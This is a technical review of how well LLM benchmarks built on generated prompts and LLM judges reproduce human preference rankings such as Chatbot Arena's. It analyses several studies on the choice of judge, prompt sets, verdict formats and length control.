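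Generating the prompts does not guarantee a good match with human rankings. MuSR, a synthetic reasoning test with multiple-choice answers, ordered only 69.7% of model pairs as Arena did, the lowest figure among the five English benchmarks. When the team used its own grading method on Arena-Hard's real-user prompts, translated where necessary, those prompts matched Arena's rankings better than the generated ones did in every language but French.

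In translation, the human rankings came from professionals who had rated up to seven systems in each of 11 language pairs for the 2024 WMT competition. The generated set put 113 of 143 pairs of systems (79.0%) in the same order as the professionals did. Four specialised automatic metrics did so for 116 to 119 pairs (81.1% to 83.2%), but they had the advantage of scoring translations of the same texts that the professionals had used. The generated set used entirely different texts, and no translator had written or checked its prompts, so coming within six system pairs of the best metric is a strong result.

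### Where the English errors fall

The appendix to *Zero-shot Benchmarking* lists every model's position in both rankings, which makes it possible to count the errors by how far apart Arena placed the two models:

| Distance in Arena's ranking | Pairs | In the right order | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Two to five places | 74 | 54 | 73% |
| Six places or more | 136 | 132 | 97% |

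The overall figure of 86% therefore combines near-perfect results on distant pairs with results little better than guessing on neighbours, so it depends on which models are compared. All 22 have publicly available weights. They include Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, a pair that developers rarely need a benchmark to tell apart.

Some errors between neighbours may be harmless near-ties, since the listed positions do not show how many points separated the models. Other errors are too large to be near-ties. Arena ranked Llama 3.1 70B second among the 22 models, but the generated set ranked it ninth. InternLM2.5 20B rose from thirteenth on Arena to seventh on the generated set. Of the 33 wrongly ordered pairs, 12 include at least one of these two models. The positions alone do not show whether the generated prompts suited these models differently from Arena's,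 or whether the judge rewarded something in their answers that voters did not.

Both rankings put Athene-V2-Chat first in English and in Chinese, so either would have been enough for a team that only wanted the best model. But the generated set would have misled a team choosing, for example, between Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+. Command R+ was seventh in the Arena ranking and third in the ranking from the generated set.

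### Why variety helped more than size

Pombal and Martins's team also varied the number of prompts. Pairwise accuracy in English rose sharply over the first 100 prompts, but the next 400 added only 2.5 points. Using more varied slots raised accuracy by more than 6 points, or about 14 of the 231 pairs. Also asking the generator for a reference answer made little difference.

One explanation is that similar prompts partly repeat the same measurement. If a model is good at travel advice, it will probably do well on the fiftieth request for travel advice too. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many people from the same household, and their formula for it applies here. Suppose that n prompts fall into groups of m similar prompts each, and that r is the correlation between a model's results on two prompts from the same group. The set is then only as informative as a smaller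 number of independent prompts:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With a modest r of 0.1, 500 prompts in ten groups of 50 give about as much information as 85 independent prompts. If the 500 prompts are in 250 groups of two instead, they give about as much as 455 independent prompts.

Variety also reduces systematic error. If every prompt asks for a formal essay, the set measures only essay writing, and adding more essay prompts just makes that measurement more precise. Other kinds of prompts reveal strengths and weaknesses that essay prompts would miss. This helps only if people actually make those kinds of requests, but a varied set is less likely to leave out something that matters.

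The experiment varied the number of slots, so it does not show which slots helped most. Topic could matter more than style, for instance, or difficulty more than either.

The levelling-off at 100 prompts also doesn't mean that 100 are enough to choose between similar models. A gain of 2.5 points is about six of the 231 pairs. The extra prompts are most likely to help with close pairs, and only 21 pairs are neighbours in the ranking, so six could be a large share of them. Distant pairs need few prompts because even a noisy measurement gets them right. Yauney and colleagues found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions, where small samples failed mainly on models with nearly equal scores.

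### Auto-Arena adds debates and a committee

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces more of Arena with language models. One model, the examiner, writes questions in the same eight categories as MT-Bench. The researchers gave it one example for each category and told it to write varied, difficult questions that a real user might ask.

Two contestants then debate each question in three rounds:

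1. Model A answers the question. Model B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up designed to expose a weakness, and A responds.
2. The two models swap roles and repeat the procedure.
3. Each model criticises the other's earlier answers and asks one more follow-up.

In one debate, the examiner asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Yi-34B made two mistakes. Its opponent, Claude 3 Haiku, pointed out both and then asked about "BANANA", which Yi-34B also got wrong. The second wrong answer made the weakness clear, since the first could have been a slip.

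A committee of the five best models in the current ranking, excluding the contestants and any model from their families, reads the whole debate. Each judge gives a verdict with reasons, reads the other judges' verdicts and may then change its own. The majority decides. This discussion raised agreement between pairs of judges from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% among human raters on MT-Bench. Higher agreement does not prove that the verdicts improved, because judges may simply follow one another.

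To save money, Zhao and colleagues did not have every model debate every other. In a tournament of nine models, each met about four opponents of similar strength and debated each of them on 40 questions. The Bradley-Terry model turned the results into scores. The whole tournament cost about $45. The team later added six newer models, and compared both rankings with Arena's English-only scores:

| Ranking method | Spearman's rho, 9 models | Spearman's rho, 15 models |
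|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 85.7% | 45.4% |
| MT-Bench | 82.9% | 88.7% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 82.1% | 76.3% |
| MMLU | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| GPQA | 36.8% | 62.9% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | −15.4% | 32.5% |

The 92.14% correlation over 15 models is far higher than chance would produce, but its lead over MT-Bench is less certain. If we treat the 15 models as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a rho of 0.92 runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.97, which includes MT-Bench's 0.89.

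The other rows also give reason to doubt the comparison. Arena-Hard falls from 85.7% to 45.4% when six models are added, although Li and colleagues measured 93.2% for it over 20 models. Some benchmarks seem to have lacked scores for some of the models. With nine models and no ties, rho can only take values 1.67 percentage points apart, and MT-Bench's 82.86% is not one of them, though it is possible with six models. If scores were missing, the first column compares the methods on different sets of models, which can easily change a correlation by more than the gaps between the top four rows.

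Pombal and Martins's team also questioned Auto-Arena's check, because the correlation for the Open LLM Leaderboard seemed too low to them. That objection is weaker because Perlitz and colleagues also found little agreement between this leaderboard and Arena, though the Arena-Hard figure is much harder to explain.

Auto-Arena is less direct evidence about generated prompts because its models debate each other, which Arena users don't see. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a more relevant version, in which the committee saw only each model's first answer to the generated question. Its rho over nine models was 86.7%, compared with 91.7% for the full method. Keeping the debates but removing the committee's discussion gave 88.3%. These differences are small. In a list of nine, swapping two correctly placed neighbours lowers rho by 1.67 points, so removing the debates lowered rho by as much as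 three such swaps would.

In Chinese, Auto-Arena reached a rho of 92.9%, but with only seven models, which is what two swaps between neighbours would give.

One clear advantage of fresh questions is that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The team searched the web for 100 questions from each of several tests and found exact matches for 2% of Auto-Arena's, compared with 18% to 42% for three established benchmarks. The gap narrowed in a looser search for similar sentences, which found matches for 28% of Auto-Arena's questions and 35% to 43% of the benchmarks'.

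### Thirty generated questions against thirty others

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether generated questions give the same result as "real-life" ones. They had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku debate 30 generated mathematics questions and 30 existing ones. GPT-4-Turbo won 80.0% of the time on the generated questions and 75.9% on the existing ones.

With so few questions, the difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The result is compatible with no difference, or with GPT-4-Turbo doing 20 points better on generated questions. A gap of that size could reverse the order of two similar models. It could not do so here, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger that it would have won on almost any set of questions. To look for self-bias, the team also had each of these two models write 30 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo again won easily on both sets.

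Sixteen of the existing questions came from college entrance exams, ten from MT-Bench and four from a school mathematics competition, so they were not real-user prompts either. The test therefore compares generated mathematics questions with expert-written ones and covers no other subject.

The team also asked two volunteers to say which of the 60 questions a model had written. Both chose "cannot tell" almost half the time, and the team concluded that people most likely cannot see a difference. The first volunteer's other answers are consistent with this, as half of them were right. But when the second volunteer made a choice, about 23 answers were right and seven wrong. Guessing would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the second volunteer could probably recognise some of the generated questions.

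### Tests on newer models

Both studies ranked models from 2023 and 2024, and their correlations may not carry over to newer ones. Even prompts from real users have sometimes matched human rankings much less closely since then. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares Arena's rankings with those from Arena-Hard 2.0, which uses real-user prompts, for 22 models that include o1, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average tau across different baseline models is 0.48, so about 74% of pairs are in the same order as in Arena. The generated English set in *Zero-shot Benchmarking* had a tau of 0.71, also with 22 models. The difference doesn't show that generated prompts are better than real ones, because the models and the grading method were different.

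The correlation can still be high when the models' human ratings are far apart. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a rho of 0.95 with human ratings for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard, across ten models whose human ratings spanned 365 points. It notes that with ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 cannot be distinguished from chance. A new generated set should therefore be judged against the correlation that real-user prompts achieve on the same models, not against a figure from 2024.

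*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses generated questions to test research agents, which are models that search the web and write reports. Two of the researchers had also worked on Auto-Arena. The examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, picks a current topic from Google Trends and collects a set of linked web pages. It uses these pages to write a grading checklist and a question that requires following a chain of links and gathering facts from several pages. If neither agent wins clearly, the next question is harder or targets the loser's weak point.

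The resulting ranking of six agents correlated closely with the ranking from Search Arena, where people vote on such answers (rho = 0.94). The two rankings differed only in the order of the last two agents. A fixed benchmark for the same kind of agent ranked the six in nearly the reverse of Search Arena's order (rho = −0.90).

But the human ranking was itself uncertain. The agents in second, third and fourth place had 1142, 1139 and 1138 points. The 4-point gap between second and fourth corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.6%, so a modest number of new votes could change the order. The examiner also produced much larger gaps than human voters did. It put o3-Search 83 points ahead of Grok-4-Search, while human voters put it ahead by one point. In this one small test, DR-Arena therefore reproduced the human order well, but not the size of the gaps between agents.

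Rankings from a generated test can also differ sharply from human rankings. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models wrote questions for one another over 3,600 rounds. Each model used its opponent's earlier results to look for a weakness. It had to supply a correct answer to each question and a way to check it, and three other models rejected faulty questions before the opponent saw them. Models earned points for answering correctly and for writing valid questions that the opponent failed, and lost points for writing faulty ones.

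Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models that Arena ranked highest of the ten, came sixth and seventh. This is partly because the ranking also depends on how well models write questions, and the judges rejected 30.0% of those from Opus 4.6. But on answers alone, the two models still came sixth and eighth, with 91.3% and 84.7% correct, while GPT-5.5 came first with 98.6%. The questions all had a single checkable answer, and many targeted a known weakness, whereas Arena's visitors also ask for advice, drafts and explanations, and vote for the answer they like better.

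If a generated prompt set relies on reference answers and faulty questions aren't removed, models could lose points for correct answers. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rejection rate, had 8.1% of its questions rejected. For some rejected questions, the model that wrote the question submitted an answer that contradicted its own calculation. Some programming questions had different answers depending on the version of the language.

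## Which matters more, the grading method or the prompts?

The grading matters far more than the prompts when the judge is weak, but the prompts matter at least as much when the judge is strong. Researchers have tested this by changing either the judge or the prompts while keeping the other fixed. Most of their experiments ranked models from 2023 and 2024. A newer experiment, with more evenly matched models, suggests that even capable judges can produce very different rankings.

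### Seven generators and seven judges

Pombal and Martins's team had seven models each write a set of English prompts from the same instruction, and then had each model grade the answers to every set. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 49 combinations produced a ranking of the same 22 models. The table gives each ranking's pairwise accuracy against Arena's ranking, in percent, with prompt generators in the rows and judges in the columns.

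| Generator | Claude | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85.3 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama 70B | 75.3 | 77.9 | 62.8 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 77.1 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 78.4 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 72.9 |
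| Qwen 14B | 80.5 | 79.2 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.2 | 79.2 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | 82.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 77.2 |
| Average | 79.3 | 79.5 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 75.3 |

The 49 accuracies come from the paper. The averages, and the shares of variation below, are new calculations based on them.

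The judges' averages run from 68.3% to 79.5%, a difference of about 26 of the 231 pairs of models. The generators' averages run from 72.9% to 77.4%, or about 11 pairs. These ranges depend only on the best and worst model in each role. A fuller comparison uses all 49 figures. Write y with the subscripts g and j for the accuracy of generator g with judge j, ȳⱼ for judge j's average, and ȳ for the average of the whole grid. The judges' share of the variation is then

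$$\frac{7\sum_j(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2}{\sum_g\sum_j(y_{gj}-\bar y)^2}$$

Judges account for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This share would be 0% if all judges had the same average accuracy and 100% if accuracy depended only on the judge. By the same calculation, generators account for 12%, and the remaining 15% is due to particular pairings of judge and generator and to chance.

Most of the difference between judges comes from the three small ones, Qwen 3B, 7B and 14B, which average between 68% and 74%. The other four (Claude, Llama and the two largest Qwen models) average between 78% and 80%, and the best and worst of them differ by 1.1 points, or two to three pairs. When only these four are counted, the best and worst generators differ by 5.1 points, or 12 pairs. Qwen 72B's prompts average 81.7%, and those from Llama and Qwen 7B average 76.6%. Leaving out the small judges lowers the judges'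 share of the variation from 73% to 4% and raises the generators' share from 12% to 63%.

Choosing four judges with similar averages is bound to shrink the judges' share. But the three excluded judges are also the smallest, so a developer could make the same choice by size, which is usually known in advance. This evidence suggests that a developer who already has a large judge would gain little from switching to another large one, and might gain more from a better generator. How much more is uncertain, because the grid has only one prompt set from each generator, and another 500 prompts from the same model would give a somewhat different accuracy.

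Some pairings of judge and prompt generator worked better than the averages would suggest. Pombal and Martins noticed that Qwen judges often did better on prompts from Qwen generators than on Claude's. Qwen 14B, for example, put 19 more pairs in the right order with Qwen 32B's prompts than with Claude's. They suggest that judges may keep to the required output format more reliably on prompts from their own model family. But at most 1.4% of any pairing's verdicts were in an unusable format, which seems too few to explain a difference of 19 pairs.

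The team repeated the experiment in three other languages. These are the same calculations for all four:

| Language | Judges' averages | Generators' averages | Judges' share | Generators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68–79% | 73–77% | 73% | 12% |
| Chinese | 77–86% | 82–85% | 75% | 9% |
| French | 69–85% | 76–83% | 61% | 16% |
| Korean | 63–82% | 54–82% | 29% | 62% |

Korean differs because of one generator, Llama. Its Korean prompts averaged 54%, while the other six generators each averaged between 80% and 82%. With Qwen 3B as the judge, Llama's prompts ordered 24 of 78 pairs correctly, much worse than guessing. On the other six generators' prompts, the judges' averages ranged from 68% to 88%, so without Llama the judge would again have mattered more. These shares describe only the models tested, because one very weak generator or judge is enough to make its role look decisive.

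It can also be hard to tell in advance which models are weak. Qwen 7B was the second-worst judge in English but the best in Chinese, where it averaged 86%, almost three points more than Claude.

### Generated prompts and Arena-Hard's under the same judge

All seven generators filled in the same slots for topic, style and difficulty, so the grid compares fairly similar sets of prompts. It can't show what would change if real users had written them. For that, Pombal and Martins's team took the 500 real-user prompts of Arena-Hard, in machine translation for the languages other than English, and applied its own grading method to the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge throughout. Converted from accuracies into numbers of pairs, the results are:

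| Language | Pairs of models | Right with generated prompts | Right with Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 231 | 198 | 209 |
| Chinese | 231 | 193 | 208 |
| French | 66 | 56 | 55 |
| Korean | 78 | 66 | 72 |

The grid has the English combination at 197 pairs, one fewer. Generated prompts lead by a single pair in French, which is no evidence that they are better. In the other languages, Arena-Hard's prompts lead by 5 to 8 percentage points. That is more than the gap between any two of the four strong judges in English, but less than the gap between a strong judge and Qwen 3B.

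In English, the generated prompts put 33 pairs in the wrong order and Arena-Hard's prompts put 22, so better prompts removed about a third of the errors. Some of the remaining 22 may come from the judge, and others may be near-ties in the human ranking.

Arena-Hard's prompts have an advantage in this test because they come from Arena's visitors, whose votes also produced the human reference ranking. If many visitors ask about code, models that are good at code will rank higher on both Arena and Arena-Hard. The generated set contained no prompts on software development, so skill at code was less likely to raise a model's score on it. Pombal and Martins therefore treat the Arena-Hard result as an upper bound on what their prompts could achieve.

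The advantage of Arena-Hard's prompts is partly specific to Arena. A company whose customers want refunds has no reason to expect them to predict its customers' preferences better than prompts generated about refunds. The experiment cannot test this because it includes no human ranking from a different group of users.

Shared users probably don't explain all of Arena-Hard's lead over generated prompts. The lead is larger in Chinese and Korean than in English, even though the Chinese and Korean reference rankings rest on conversations in those languages and Arena-Hard's prompts began as English questions. Difficulty may also play a part, since a simple question that every model answers well does little to separate them. Li and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-4-Turbo rated highly for qualities such as specificity and problem-solving, whereas Pombal and Martins's team asked for an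 "easy" prompt about one time in five.

### Two prompt sets and twelve judges

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a strong judge to compare each answer with a fixed model's answer, and Arena-Hard has matched Arena's ranking more closely. Its developers attributed this to their choice of prompts. But the benchmarks also differ in the form of the verdict, since AlpacaEval's judge only picks the better answer and Arena-Hard's chooses one of five labels. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separately tested the prompts, the judge, the form of the verdict and the rule for combining verdicts.

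They ranked 18 models that stood high on Arena in July 2024, using published answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval. Twelve judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, gave three forms of verdict:

- a score from 0 to 9 for each answer;
- a plain comparison, in which the judge names the better of two answers;
- a comparison with five labels, from significantly better to significantly worse.

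Judges compared either every pair of models or each model with GPT-4-0314 only. The researchers ranked models by their mean or median score, or converted the scores into wins and losses. They ranked models from wins and losses with the Bradley-Terry model or by the share of comparisons each model won. For plain comparisons of all pairs, these two methods gave practically the same ranking.

The table shows Spearman's rho with Arena's ranking for two of the judges. All rows except the first two use the Bradley-Terry model.

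| Form of verdict and rule | GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval prompts | GPT-4-turbo, Arena-Hard prompts | Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval prompts | Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, mean | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Scores, median | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Scores, turned into wins and losses | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Plain comparison, all pairs | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
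| Five labels, all pairs | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Plain comparison with GPT-4-0314 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Five labels with GPT-4-0314 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

In plain comparisons of all pairs, Arena-Hard's prompts gave a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's for all 12 judges. Gao and colleagues write that this was always the case, but AlpacaEval's prompts did better in five of the 48 combinations of judge, form and rule in their main table, all based on scores. In one of these, shown in the table above, the researchers turned Llama 3.1 70B's scores into wins and losses, and rho was 0.88 with AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 with Arena-Hard's.

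The pattern is similar to the one in the grid of generators and judges. With plain comparisons on Arena-Hard's prompts, rho ranged from 0.28 for the weakest judge to 0.94 for the best. The three strongest judges (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) were only 0.01 apart. Switching from AlpacaEval's prompts to Arena-Hard's raised their average rho from 0.90 to 0.94. GPT-4-turbo ordered 136 of the 153 pairs of models correctly with AlpacaEval's prompts and 141 with Arena-Hard's.

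A few judges depended much more on the prompts. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had a rho below 0.5 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.84 on Arena-Hard's. Neither set is synthetic, so these results show how much the choice of prompts can matter, but not how synthetic prompts would have done.

### The form of the verdict and the rule for combining verdicts

The same judge can perform very well or very poorly depending on the grading method. On the same AlpacaEval answers, Llama 3.1 70B had a rho of 0.90 with plain comparisons and 0.18 with median scores. That difference is far larger than the one between the two prompt sets.

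Gao and colleagues found that many smaller judges give nearly the same score to most answers. Averaging those scores hides small but consistent differences between models. If model A scores 7.1, 7.1 and 4.0 on three prompts and model B scores 7.0 on all of them, A wins two of the three comparisons but has the lower mean, 6.07 against 7.0. Whether A should rank higher depends on how serious its one failure was. Arena's votes record only which answer won, so a ranking based on wins is closer to what Arena measures.

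However, converting scores into wins and losses did not always help. With Mixtral 8x7B as the judge, it raised rho from 0.21 to 0.48 on AlpacaEval's prompts but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.27 on Arena-Hard's.

Gao and colleagues conclude that plain comparisons work much better than scores for weaker judges and about as well for strong ones. Their appendix contains some clear exceptions. On AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4o mini had a rho of 0.87 with mean scores and 0.68 with plain comparisons, and Qwen2.5 72B had 0.86 and 0.46. Neither is an especially weak judge, so a developer can't safely choose between scores and comparisons based on a judge's general reputation.

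Arena-Hard's five labels usually did worse than a plain comparison. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge and GPT-4-0314 as the fixed opponent, they lowered rho from 0.93 to 0.89 on Arena-Hard's own prompts. This supports the view that Arena-Hard's success comes from its prompts, and suggests that the five labels may even have hurt its results. But the judges in this experiment had to answer with a label alone, and a judge that first writes out its reasons might make better use of five labels.

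Comparing every pair of answers takes many more verdicts than scoring each answer once. With 18 models and 500 prompts, judging each pair in both orders takes 500 × 18 × 17 = 153,000 verdicts, while scoring takes 9,000. Gao and colleagues therefore also limited the number of comparisons to the number of scores, and found that using more prompts with few comparisons each worked better than using fewer prompts with many. Comparing each model only with GPT-4-0314 avoided most of the verdicts and, for most strong judges, gave almost the same correlation.

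Pombal and Martins's team found small differences on its generated English prompts too. With Claude as the judge, scores from 1 to 6 ordered 197 pairs correctly, Arena-Hard's method 195, and comparisons with GPT-4o's answers 191. With Llama as the judge, scores ordered 193 pairs correctly and comparisons of all models 188. The grid shows only 189 pairs for what seems to be the same combination of Claude's prompts and Llama's scores. If so, the count can differ by four pairs even when both figures come from scores, and differences of this size shouldn't decide between scores and comparisons.

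### Length control changes the ranking without new prompts

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval changes only the grading. It keeps the same prompts, model answers and judge verdicts, but uses a different rule to turn the verdicts into a ranking.

Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Length control estimates how much of a model's success comes from this, in much the same way as Arena's style control. In simplified form, the chance that the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference model's is

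$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\varphi z)}}$$

Here θ is the model's advantage at equal length, z measures how much longer its answer is than the reference model's, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The full formula also has a term for the difficulty of each prompt. A program estimates θ and φ from the existing verdicts, then sets z to zero to calculate the win rate the model would have if both models' answers were equally long.

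Suppose the judge prefers a model's answers to the reference model's 60% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If the model's longer answers account for 0.50 in log-odds, its advantage at equal length is −0.09, and its length-controlled win rate is about 48%. Controlling for length moves the model from ahead of the reference model to slightly behind it, using the same answers and verdicts.

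In Xu and colleagues' comparison with Arena, length control raised AlpacaEval 2.0's tau over all pairs from 0.815 to 0.869. Changing only the grading rule thus improved the ranking about as much as better prompts did in Gao and colleagues' experiment with strong judges. On close pairs, however, tau was lower with length control. The two close-pair results are hard to compare, because length control changes the scores and therefore which pairs count as close, but they provide no evidence that it helps rank similar models.

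How much to correct for length also depends on what the ranking should measure. Some users want longer answers because they contain more information, so removing the whole effect of length can make the benchmark match those users' votes less well.

### Why accuracy on single answers is a poor guide

A common way to choose a judge is to check how often it picks the answer that a human rater preferred. Gao and colleagues tested whether this identifies the judges that produce the best rankings. Using AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human verdicts on the answers of 22 models, they ordered their 12 judges once by how often each agreed with the human verdicts and once by how well each judge's ranking of the models matched the human ranking. The two orders differed substantially, even though both were based on the same answers.

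The order based on rankings carried over much better to other data. It was close to the order the researchers had obtained with Arena as the reference, even though the prompts and models were different. The order of the judges was also similar on AlpacaEval's and Arena-Hard's prompts. Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for this, but the positions they list give 0.90.

A judge's accuracy on single answers doesn't show which models benefit from its errors, and this affects the ranking. A developer who wants to rank models should therefore compare the judge's rankings with people's. This requires human verdicts on answers from several models and a record of which model wrote each answer. Many datasets for testing judges lack one or the other.

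Agreement on individual verdicts is still informative when it is very low. Han and Kim measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and by far the worst ranking of their five judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the best rankings, very close to the human one, but their kappas were only 0.27 and 0.30. A judge can therefore disagree with people about many answers and still rank the models almost as they do.

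### Capable judges on more similar models

In the experiments with older models, strong judges were almost interchangeable. But when Han and Kim compared nine leading models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, changing only the judge moved tau with the human ranking from 0.17 to 0.89.

The larger judges did not match the human voters more closely. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six pairs differently from the voters, while the smaller and cheaper Haiku did so for two. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they did not test this. If they are right, improving a judge's ability to recognise correct answers could make it less accurate at predicting votes.

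GPT-6 Luna and Haiku both ran with reasoning turned off. Haiku was still one of the two best judges, so turning reasoning off isn't enough by itself to make a model a poor judge. It may have affected Luna more, though, which could explain Luna's poor result.

More verdicts from the same judge would not have solved the problem, because if a judge tends to favour the wrong model, they only make the wrong result more certain. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference and measured how many verdicts a judge needed for at least 95% of random samples to favour the model people preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight. But even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet did not reach that level on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

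A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, which is higher than Opus or Sonnet alone but lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. A panel can protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is bad from relying on that one. It does not beat the best judge if most of its members are worse.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found that the choice of judge matters more than other design decisions. They varied the judge model, the rating scale and the amount of detail in the instructions. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and decided whether answers to difficult questions were correct. The judge model was the largest source of variation in both tasks. The judges marked the answers as accurately with low reasoning effort as with medium.

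In the marking task, equally accurate judges could still make different kinds of mistakes. Judges marked 96.5% of answers correctly on average, but some were much more likely than others to accept wrong answers. The share of mistakes that came from accepting wrong answers could differ by up to 56 percentage points between judges. At the average error rate, switching between judges that far apart would change a contestant's measured accuracy by about 4 points.

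A judge's leniency matters a great deal when comparing scores from two studies that used different judges. It matters less within a single ranking, because a judge that is equally lenient towards every model raises all the scores but keeps their order. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not rank models, so their results do not show how often a judge is more lenient towards some models than others.

The 96.5% figure also needs some caution. For 553 of the 600 answers, the correct verdict was whichever one at least 90% of the tested judge designs agreed on, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would have counted as correct.

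### Similar models expose the weaknesses of both

Gao and colleagues also measured the close-pair correlation using pairs chosen by their gap in Arena scores instead of their gap on the benchmark. They excluded pairs whose margins of error overlapped on Arena, so that the benchmark would not be faulted for failing to order models that people could not separate either. As they reduced the largest permitted gap, tau fell sharply for almost every combination of judge, prompts and form of verdict.

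With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when Gao and colleagues kept only pairs of models up to roughly 40 points apart, a gap at which people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. If tau started at 0.75, the value for plain comparisons of all pairs, pairwise accuracy fell from about 87% to 75%. Xu and colleagues found a much steeper fall when they chose pairs by the benchmark's own gap. Some of their close pairs were near-ties on Arena, which Gao and colleagues excluded, and this may explain part of the difference. The remaining drop is a real weakness, and neither a strong judge nor Arena-Hard's prompts removed it.

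Arena has come closer by fitting both the grading method and the prompts to its own users. It trained a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, on millions of its users' votes. When a new model comes out, Arena has it answer prompts that users have already submitted. The reward model scores each new answer and the answer another model already gave to the same prompt. Arena converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the new model would win the vote, then combines these predicted votes with real votes on the older models.

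In a 2026 test, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April and applied it to models released later. The ranking correlation with human votes exceeded 0.98. Across more than 40 models, the system chose the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. At a 10-point gap, people prefer the better model only about 51% of the time. The reward model also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

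This shows that automatic grading can distinguish very similar models when the prompts come from Arena's visitors, the reward model is trained on their votes, and all the older models in the ranking have real votes. A version of the test with generated prompts would show how much of the accuracy depends on the reward model alone, but Arena did not publish one.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

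When no human votes are available, checking a language model judge against other model judges can be misleading. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people to rate how helpful a model's answers were and how well they protected private information, in 90 scenarios such as drafting an email that involves personal details. Five language models also rated the answers. The models agreed closely with one another, but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the users' ratings.

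The users also disagreed with one another about identical answers, which limits how well any judge could predict a single user's ratings. If the ratings of any two users have a correlation of r, a perfect prediction of the average user's rating has a correlation of only √r with a single user's ratings. With an r of 0.2, for example, the limit would be 0.45. Low correlations with individuals therefore don't prove that a judge would rank models wrongly for users as a group. They do show that agreement among the judges was weak evidence of these users' opinions, since the judges agreed with one another far more than the users did.

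Judges on Arena's prompts also have many of the same disagreements with people. Han and Kim compared Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on 2,351 votes where all three picked a winner. All three chose the answer that the voter had rejected 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Each pair of answers had only one voter, so some of these cases may be unusual votes. Han and Kim also cite an Arena study in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

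Rankings can also suffer when quality is largely a matter of taste. In tests of marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) finds that the rho between automated judges' rankings of models and those of human panels is typically 0.35 or less. Rho varies with the judge and the type of prompt, and replacing the judge often changes the order of the models. Several judges favoured answers from OpenAI's o3. The paper links this to grading instructions that reward clarity, brevity and structure, and recommends expert review instead of automatic rankings. For this kind of work, better prompts would help little until the grading reflects what people like.

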